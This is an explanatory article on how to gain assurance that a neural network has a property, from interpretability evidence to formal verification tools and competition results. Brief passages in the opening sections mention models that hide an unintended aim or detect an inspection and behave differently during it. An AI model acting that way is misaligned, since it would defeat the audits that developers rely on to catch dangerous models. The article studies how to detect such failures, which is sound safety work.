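# Showing that a neural network has a property: evidence from formal proof to visualisation

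## What it means to assure that a model has a property

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the inner workings of models understandable to people. Most of the models studied are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A network's developer can see every number inside it and can compute its answer to any given input by running it. It is much harder to establish general facts about the network, such as whether it will still recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, or whether training has left it with an aim that nobody intended. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

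Here, a property is a general statement about a model's behaviour or internal workings, and assurance is justified confidence that a model has a stated property. Interpretability is one way to gain that confidence. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) introduces it as a means to enable assurance in machine-learning systems. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) observes that people use interpretability to confirm other things they want from a system, including fairness, privacy, reliability and robustness. The need for interpretability also differs between projects. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, contrasts a project that must explain an accident afterwards for legal reasons with one where no accident is permissible, so its engineers have to foresee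 the system's behaviour.

### Assurance among the goals of interpretability

The word "interpretability" has long covered several aims. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that the task was underspecified and that many papers declared their models interpretable without argument. Robert Kirk's post *What is Interpretability?*, published on 17 March 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, tried to reduce the confusion by asking what each method is for. In a follow-up that May, Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) refer to the post as their own earlier writing.

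The post lists five goals: predicting behaviour, assurance of properties, persuasion of properties, improving a model's performance, and debugging. Predicting behaviour means foreseeing what a model will do in a new situation that nobody has described fully enough to simulate. (Given a full description, it is easier to run the model and look.) One example is predicting whether an agent will smash the red vase in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. Assurance of properties is a broader goal. According to the post, the two goals overlap, since "the model never acts against human interest" is both a property and a prediction about a very large class of situations.

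A single run of the model settles a prediction about a single case. It can also refute a statement about all cases, but no practical number of runs can confirm one. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, tiny by present standards, has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each. That makes about 10^1888 different images, so confidence about all of them has to rest on something other than testing each one.

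The post treats this confidence as a matter of degree. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model meets a precise specification, provides the strongest assurance. Visualisations or explanations of behaviour that only suggest the property provide the weakest. According to the post, influence functions, which identify the training examples that most affected a decision, give "a small amount of assurance" that a model reasons correctly about its inputs.

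Persuasion of properties looks similar from the outside, but the post treats it more as a danger than as a goal. Its aim is for a person, perhaps an auditor or a customer, to believe that the model has the property, whether or not it does. The post warns of attractive pictures that seem to show a model doing the right thing but don't depend on the model's parameters at all. It suggests that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, may be such pictures. This can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers who have no better way to validate a method than to see whether its output convinces people will tend to keep the methods that do. Been Kim (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Doshi-Velez, makes the point more bluntly in her lecture slides, where she writes that users liking an explanation "says nothing" and that an evaluation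 should start from the task for which someone wants the explanation.

For assurance, that task is usually a decision about whether to release or use a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging all interpretability research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. The clearest example is an audit, in which developers inspect what a model has learned before deploying it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post of November 2019, reports the interpretability researcher's argument that such tools give developers a "mulligan", or second try, because they can discard a model that has learned something dangerous and train again. The post limits this argument to models that are not actively trying to deceive the tools. Kirk and colleagues add that when an audit finds a misaligned model, it offers no next step except training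 another one and hoping it is aligned.

### The parts of a network

A network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output might be a score for each label the network can give. The network computes the output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and applies a simple non-linear function. Verification researchers most often assume this function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the units produce are called activations, and they change with every input.

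A network small enough to follow by hand shows all of this. Let it take two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and let it have one layer of two units:

h1 = ReLU(a − b)
h2 = ReLU(b − a)
output = h1 + h2

The network computes the distance between its two inputs. For example, when a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the activations are h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, and the output is 0.5.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's weights and activations to work out which algorithm the network carries out. The AI Alignment Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page contrasts it with attributing an output to parts of one input, such as finding the pixels that led a vision model to answer "horse". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes features as the fundamental units of representation and circuits as carrying out the computation over them. A feature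 is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. In the small network, h1 stands for whether a is larger than b, and by how much. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers credit with a particular task. In this example, it is the two units and their weights.

Researchers test such a reading by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the computation and observing what changes. With h2 fixed at zero, the small network still answers correctly whenever a is at least as large as b, but outputs zero whenever b is larger. This supports the reading that h2 handles those cases. In a network with billions of weights, a feature may spread across thousands of units, and nobody knows the correct reading to compare with.

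### Three forms of property

Properties come in three forms, and evidence that works well for one may be nearly useless for another. In the formulas below, f is the network and x is an input.

**For every input in a set, the output meets a condition.** *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) writes this as a function g that must never fall below zero:

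g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in X

A common example is local robustness, the property that no small change to a given input changes the answer. For a photograph of a stop sign, X might be the set of all images that differ from it by at most 1% of full brightness in any pixel, and g the score for "stop sign" minus the highest score for any other label. One counterexample is enough to show that a property of this form does not hold. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a function that returns its input unchanged, with the claim that the output is at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The claim is false because the input 0.99 is within that range and the output is 0.99.

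**On average over a distribution, a score is at least b.** With D for the distribution from which the inputs come and s for the score, the formula is

E[s(x, f(x))] ≥ b, for x drawn from D

A hospital might want to know that a network correctly reads at least 95% of chest X-rays drawn from a distribution D that represents the hospital's patients. A network with this property may still misread one X-ray in twenty, and all the errors may concern the same rare disease. The property also applies only to D, so if the scanner or the patients change, it doesn't cover the new X-rays.

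**The model's internal mechanism is of a certain kind.** This means that f computes its outputs using an algorithm from a given class K. The example that matters most to alignment researchers, given by Kirk and colleagues, is whether an agent contains an unaligned mesa-optimiser. This would mean that the trained model itself searches for ways to reach an objective other than the one its developers wanted.

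Tests of outputs alone cannot show whether a network's mechanism has a property. Suppose that a second small network has three units, ReLU(a − b), ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), and that its output is twice the first unit, minus the second, plus the third. It gives exactly the same answers as the network above for all a and b between 0 and 1, but it computes them differently, and outside that range the outputs can differ. For a = −1 and b = 0, the first network outputs 1, which is the correct distance, and the second outputs 0. People care about mechanisms largely because they hope that knowledge of how a model works will still apply in situations where nobody has tried it.

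### Sound and complete

If a property is specified precisely, a program can try to prove that a network has it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a sound algorithm as one that never reports that a property holds when it does not, and a complete algorithm as one that recognises every property the network has. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* also requires a complete algorithm to reach a proof or counterexample in finite time, though that time can be too long to be practical.

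*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, defines soundness and completeness in terms of the answers a program can return, which are "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A sound program returns "holds" only when the property holds. A complete program never returns "unknown", and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. Soundness alone does not make a program useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

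The small network from before shows how a sound method can fail to prove something true. Its output is the distance between its two inputs, which are at most 1 apart, so the output never exceeds 1. A quick method might bound each unit separately. It would find that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they are too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because they don't account for the fact that only one of the two units can be positive at a time. *FAME* (2026) describes this outcome, where the bounds are too loose to prove a true property, as a "don't know" state. A slower method would treat the cases a ≥ b and a < b separately and prove the claim in each.

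Papers can describe soundness in seemingly opposite terms. *FAME* explains it as "no false positives", whereas *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) links it to the absence of false negatives. In both papers, a sound method never reports that a property holds when it is violated. The terms differ because *FAME* counts a certified property as the positive result, while the 2022 paper counts a detected violation as positive.

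Whether a tool is sound depends on its implementation as well as its algorithm. The 2019 survey reports that the original implementation of DLV, one of the tools it covers, is complete but may not be sound, while the survey's own implementation of the same method is sound but not complete.

### Four questions to put to any evidence

Most evidence about neural networks is not a proof, and the terms "sound" and "complete" barely apply to a heat map or an ablation experiment. We can compare different kinds of evidence by asking which inputs each one covers, which object it describes, how it could be wrong, and what a human must still judge.

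Evidence about a model can cover every input in a defined set, a random sample of inputs, or a few examples that a researcher picked because they looked interesting. The coverage has to match the property. An explanation of one decision covers only one input, but Kirk and colleagues found that most alignment proposals need methods with a global view of a model's reasoning, which they expected to be harder to build. They also noted that when each model helps to train the next, a method may only have to show that nothing important changed between one version and its successor, provided that people had good reason to trust the version they started from.

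Evidence that a model has a property may be about something other than the system people use, and this is easy to overlook. A proof normally concerns a mathematical function with exact arithmetic, whereas the system runs on a chip that rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks for which this difference causes every sound verifier its authors knew of to give wrong results. Ward notes that an explanation can be the model itself, if the model is simple enough, or an approximate model that stands in for it. In the second case, any assurance applies first to the approximation. Evidence can also be about whether a training process tends to produce unaligned mesa-optimisers, rather than whether a particular trained agent contains one.

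Different kinds of evidence can be wrong in different ways. A verifier can have a bug. A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, or come from the wrong population. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model computes. If the model can detect an inspection and behave differently during it, as the caveat to Olah's argument supposes, every method that relies on observing the model's behaviour is open to the same failure at once.

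Every method requires some human judgement. According to the post, even with automatic verification, where the program does nearly all the work, a person has to decide what to verify. Saliency maps and pictures of features require far more judgement from the viewer, who must decide what the picture means, whether it is relevant to the property, and whether a bad model would have produced a different picture.

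### How far evidence should move confidence

That last matter has a numerical form. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the property holds, divided by the probability of seeing it if the property does not hold. To update a belief, one expresses it as odds and multiplies by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an auditor thinks a model is 50% likely to have the property (odds of 1 to 1), then sees a display of the model's internals that looks right. If such displays look right for 90% of models with the property and 80% of models without it, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the auditor's confidence should rise to about 53%. If they look right for 90% of models with the property and only 1% of models without it, the ratio is 90, and confidence should rise to about 99%. These figures and all those in the table are illustrative.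 The table's last column is for an auditor who starts out much more sceptical.

| Looks right for good models | Looks right for bad models | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | about 53% | about 1.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 99% | about 48% |

The auditor may be looking at the same picture in all three rows. The picture doesn't show how often a bad model would have produced it, so it can fully persuade the auditor while providing almost no assurance. The top row is the worrying case described in the post, a visualisation that does not depend on the model's parameters. It looks equally good whatever the model is like, so it should not change anyone's mind. The last column shows that even with a strong ratio, it can remain uncertain whether the model has the property if the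 property was improbable to begin with.

Proofs fit the same scheme. An ideal sound method never returns "holds" for a model that lacks the property, so the ratio is infinite. If bugs cause a real method to return "holds" for one bad model in 10,000, and it returns "holds" for 30% of good models, the ratio is 3,000. That is far better than any row of the table, although the method fails to certify most good models. Incompleteness makes a "holds" result less frequent but does not weaken it as evidence.

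The ratio can also worsen with use. If a developer discards a model that fails an inspection and trains a new one in the same way, a pass is as informative as before. If the developer instead adjusts the training until the display looks right, a pass may be weaker evidence, because the adjustments may produce bad models that pass. In a later forum comment, Kirk argued that using an interpretability tool only to select among finished models puts much less pressure on the tool than training against it directly, but that enough rounds of selection could also make it unreliable. Kirk and colleagues had already warned that a filter that catches only some misaligned models might leave behind the especially malicious ones.

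Both percentages in a likelihood ratio describe how a method behaves across many models, so inspecting one model is not enough to measure them. The rate for bad models is harder to obtain because it requires a collection of models known to lack the property. If the property is something like the absence of a hidden aim, researchers generally have to build those models themselves.

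## Proofs that cover every input: formal verification of neural networks

A proof doesn't need a collection of models known to lack the property, but someone has to state the property mathematically, and a program has to reason about every input in a set at once.

### The search for a counterexample

A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs, and a description of the outputs that would violate the property. The verifier searches for an input x in X whose output f(x) matches that description. If it finds one, the result is called SAT (satisfiable), and the input is a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the network. If it proves that no such input exists, the result is called UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the property holds for all of X.

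Local robustness, the property in the stop-sign example, fits this form. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if every input x′ satisfies

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ f gives x and x′ the same label

The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value, so every pixel of an image may change by up to δ at the same time.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

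Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues moved to networks with 300 units, developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether and how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The system relied on a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks could replace the table in less than 3 MB.

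Each network has six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests cannot rule out faults in the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points.

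Each ReLU is either active, when it passes on a positive sum, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard procedure called the simplex method can solve. The difficulty for a verifier is that 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90.

Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to choose a state. It works as follows:

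1. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the incoming sum and one for the output, and at first lets them disagree.
2. It repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits, or a pair that disagrees, and adjusts the values to repair it.
3. As it works, it derives tighter limits on the variables. If these show that a sum must be positive, that unit is active and needs no further attention.
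4. If it has repaired the same pair five times without success, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.

Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. In a comparison on eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two.

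The researchers then checked ten properties of the kind an aviation engineer might ask for. The table shows seven of them, with the total time across all the networks for which the check produced an answer.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
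| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two situations) | Proved for all 42 networks in both | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
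| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer | – |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The two sets of counterexamples led to opposite conclusions. For property 8, the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, and its developers planned to retrain it. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat the previous advice, which meant that the property didn't express what the developers wanted.

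Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05, so the true limit lies between the two. A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many inputs, but only those in a small box around one point, so these results don't establish robustness elsewhere.

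### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, in this case by running the network once. But nobody has found an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

To show that finding the answer is hard, the proof turns a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network represents a clause with the terms q1, q2 and q3 by

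c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

This equals 1 if at least one of the terms is true, and 0 otherwise. The network computes the negation of x as 1 − x and outputs the sum of the n clause values, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the output equal to n. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

The argument works only if every input is exactly or nearly 0 or 1, but a real network also accepts values such as 0.5. The paper adds units to exclude these values, requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this expression equals 0 at x = 0.5, so the requirement does not exclude that value. An easy fix is for the query to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which for x between 0 and 1 happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

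NP-completeness is a worst-case result. It implies that any complete verifier will probably be very slow on some networks, but it does not determine how slow the verifier will be on the networks people build.

### Intervals, lines and splits

Most leading verifiers now work from the outputs' limits. They compute a bound on what the network can output over all of X, and if the bound is good enough, the property holds. A small network shows how the main techniques differ. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1:

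h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The largest possible value of y is 2, for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Suppose a safety requirement is that y must never exceed 2.5. The network meets this requirement, and the task is to prove it.

**Interval bound propagation** computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, one layer at a time. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of x1 − x2 and h2. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 4. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the bound is too loose because the method doesn't track that h1 and h2 depend on the same x2. In fact y cannot reach 4, since h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

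This is an example of abstract interpretation, in which a program tracks a simple shape containing all possible values instead of tracking each value. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* warns that the technique can make "stupid mistakes" when the shape is much too large, but says that it works well in practice. It also describes theoretical results that extend the universal approximation property, the ability of networks to approximate continuous functions, to networks that can be verified using intervals. But the effort needed to construct such a network probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

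**Linear relaxation** keeps track of the shared inputs. It is the basis of CROWN, a method from 2018 on which several current tools build. If a ReLU's incoming sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then a straight line lies above the ReLU's graph over that range:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. This gives

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
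h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1
y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. For lower bounds, the method places another line below the graph, whose slope can be chosen freely between 0 and 1. In a deeper network, CROWN replaces each layer's units with such lines, working backwards from the output until the bounds depend only on the inputs. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

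**Branch and bound** divides the problem when a bound is too loose, and bounds each part. One way to divide it is to split the range of inputs. If x2 lies between 0 and 1, then x1 + x2 is at most 2 and x1 − x2 is at most 1, so the interval bound is y ≤ 3. By symmetry, the other half has the same bound, so y ≤ 3 for all inputs. With n equal slices of x2, the interval bound is y ≤ 2 + 2/n, so four slices are enough to prove the required bound of 2.5.

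The other way to split is by the state of a ReLU. If h1 is inactive, then y = h2 ≤ 2, which closes that case. If h1 is active, then h1 = x1 + x2, but using the line for h2 still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits again on h2. If h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. If h2 is active, the x2 terms cancel and y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. Together, the three closed cases prove that the maximum is exactly 2.

| Method | Proven bound on y |
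|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 |
| Intervals, x2 split at 0 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 |
| Intervals, x2 in four slices | 2.5 |
| Linear relaxation, split on both ReLUs | 2 |

Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into four parts makes 1,024 boxes, but cutting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image in two makes 2^3,072. ReLU splitting must end, since a network has finitely many units, but it may take up to 2^n cases for n units. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones. Whether the search finishes in practice depends on how tight the bounds are, because a case that a bound settles early doesn't need to be split further.

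### What verifiers solved in 2026

The best current picture comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The regular track, the main part of the competition, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks.

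A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. It scores zero if it runs out of time. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the scores so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scaled scores across benchmarks.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
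| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and also came first in 2025. Vibecheck uses many of the same techniques. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that attacks the network to find counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found but only about a quarter of the proofs, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in proving properties rather than refuting them.

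The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. The competition uses the ten original properties and applies the first four to all 45 networks, which gives 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The top three tools solved all of them, including property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had run out of time. The hardware differs from 2017, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

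The winner solved 94% of all instances, including every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, but its share varied widely between benchmarks. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small text classifiers, and without it the overall share is 91%.

| Benchmark | Network's task | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
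| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | Controlling a drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying small images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 80% |
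| Challenging certified training | Classifying small images | – | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | Classifying small images | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

These percentages don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images. To make the test harder, the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that basic CROWN could already verify. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes images with known counterexamples.

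An instance that counts as solved may have been answered wrongly. For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a working counterexample, so a wrong "holds" is penalised only if some tool finds one. The penalty is also small enough that guessing raises a tool's score on average if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation and sometimes reports "holds" when it finds none. Its own description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

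On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers caution that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because they filtered out most of the instances with known counterexamples. Elsewhere in the regular track, ten of ACT's answers were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Until someone independently confirms ACT's 77 additional proofs, 123 is the safer estimate of how many of these instances verifiers can prove.

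Two benchmarks address this problem by including instances with known answers. One encodes 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT formulas as networks, using a construction inspired by the hardness proof in *Reluplex*. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples placed where standard attacks have trouble finding them. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 instances and received its only penalty of the regular track on this benchmark.

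### What the number of parameters hides

Results on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, greatly overstate how well verification scales. The winning verifier proved all 18 of the network's properties, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can vary, most units deep in the network barely change and few ReLUs can switch state, so the verifier has few cases to check. The same network can therefore be easy or impossible to verify, depending on how much of the input can vary.

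Other large networks in the competition have few free inputs. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another joins an image generator to a second network that judges its images, and the combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A benchmark for indoor robots covers classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, but it considers only camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

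The way a network is written also affects how hard its properties are to prove. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more ReLUs whose state is uncertain, which makes the same property harder to prove. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN still solved every problem, while PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

By contrast, the vision transformers are tiny but hard to verify. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention, which multiplies activations together and normalises them with exponentials. A verifier needs looser approximations for these operations than for ReLUs alone. The two networks in the benchmark have two and three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify 59.8% and 62.2% of ordinary test images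 correctly. Although the property allows each colour value to change by only 1/255, a single step of brightness, the winner proved it for only 123 of the 200 selected images.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, for example by adding interval bounds to the quantity that training minimises. The designer of the "challenging certified training" benchmark used a method of this kind to produce six image classifiers close to the state of the art in certified robustness. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For three of the networks the results were:

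| Images and allowed change | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and proven robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Training for the larger change lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 percentage points. Across all six networks, 5% of the queries ran out of time, and for one network 14% did. These figures give a fairer picture of verification than the competition's percentages because they cover whole test sets. They show that researchers can get proofs for a good part of the inputs if they accept a less accurate network.

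### Properties that have precise statements

Most verified properties are forms of local robustness, but the competition includes several others. One property, for networks that stream video or estimate the size of a database query's result, is monotonicity, which means that a larger input must produce a larger output. Others bound the prediction error, so that the network's answer stays within a stated range for every input in an interval. A Collins Aerospace network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last has if-then properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges.

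One benchmark uses a network that takes electricity demand as input and proposes how much each generator in a power grid should produce. The task is to determine whether, as demand varies, the worst violation of the grid's physical constraints stays within a tolerance. The winner solved 68 of the 69 instances.

Controller stability is the most ambitious of the verified properties, because it concerns a system's behaviour over time. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is lowest at the target state. If this quantity always decreases as the system moves through a region it never leaves, the system will settle at the target. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, the controller, the Lyapunov function and a model of a drone's motion form one small network, and the verifier must cover a whole region of the drone's possible states. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved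 any of these properties, and both solved all 80 instances. The result applies to the motion model, which only approximates the drone.

Robustness can also be global, meaning it holds around every input, not just chosen ones. Katz and colleagues expressed this by placing two copies of a network side by side, feeding them inputs at most δ apart, and requiring every pair of outputs to differ by at most ε. This encoding doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small box, and they succeeded only on small networks. The competition's standard file format could not express properties over several copies of a network until a new version appeared in 2026.

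All these properties are conditions on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. No such condition expresses the absence of a hidden aim, so a verifier cannot check for it. A developer could verify a narrower consequence, such as a limit on a controller's output across a given set of states, but the proof would cover only that consequence.

### Attempts on language

Text adds a difficulty because a small change to a sentence has no obvious numerical meaning. The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by verifying a small network that takes a language model's output as its input. The benchmark starts from two safety-related collections of sentences, one in which users ask a chatbot whether it is human and one in which they ask medical questions. For each sentence of the relevant class, it uses variants with the same meaning, made by changing characters and words and by having a chatbot rephrase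 the sentence. The language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each variant into a list of numbers. The set X is the smallest box around these lists in 30 dimensions. The property is that the small network, a classifier with 128 hidden units, gives the right class at every point in the box.

A proof therefore covers only the classifier and the box, not Sentence-BERT or any rewording that lands outside the box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The winner found that the property fails in 662 of the 1,080 instances and holds in the other 418. The designers suggest using such classifiers to filter messages before they reach a larger model, in which case the proof applies only to the filter.

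Other work addresses language models. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses model checking, a family of methods that explore the states a system can reach. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express statements such as "an unsafe state follows with probability at most 1%". Such a guarantee concerns the probabilities of a model's outputs, whereas a robustness proof covers every input in a set. The NeuralSAT team has proposed extending its kind of method to language models in *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite. None of the benchmarks their report describes contains a network that generates text, and the largest transformer in its vision benchmark has 76,000 parameters.

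## What a proof leaves open: the specification, the world and the hardware

The proofs described so far show that a mathematical function meets a condition that someone wrote down. People who rely on a proof usually want to know something else, such as whether a drone will avoid a collision. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used program-testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He sees a substantial difficulty for formal methods in the gap between each of these and the next. Any of these gaps can make a correct proof misleading.

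### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The common 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2^53, which is about 9 quadrillion, it can represent only even whole numbers. A computer therefore has to round 2^53 + 1, and under the usual rule it rounds to 2^53. This makes the order of a calculation matter:

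(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both answers are 1. In the 32-bit format, the same thing happens at 2^24, or about 17 million.

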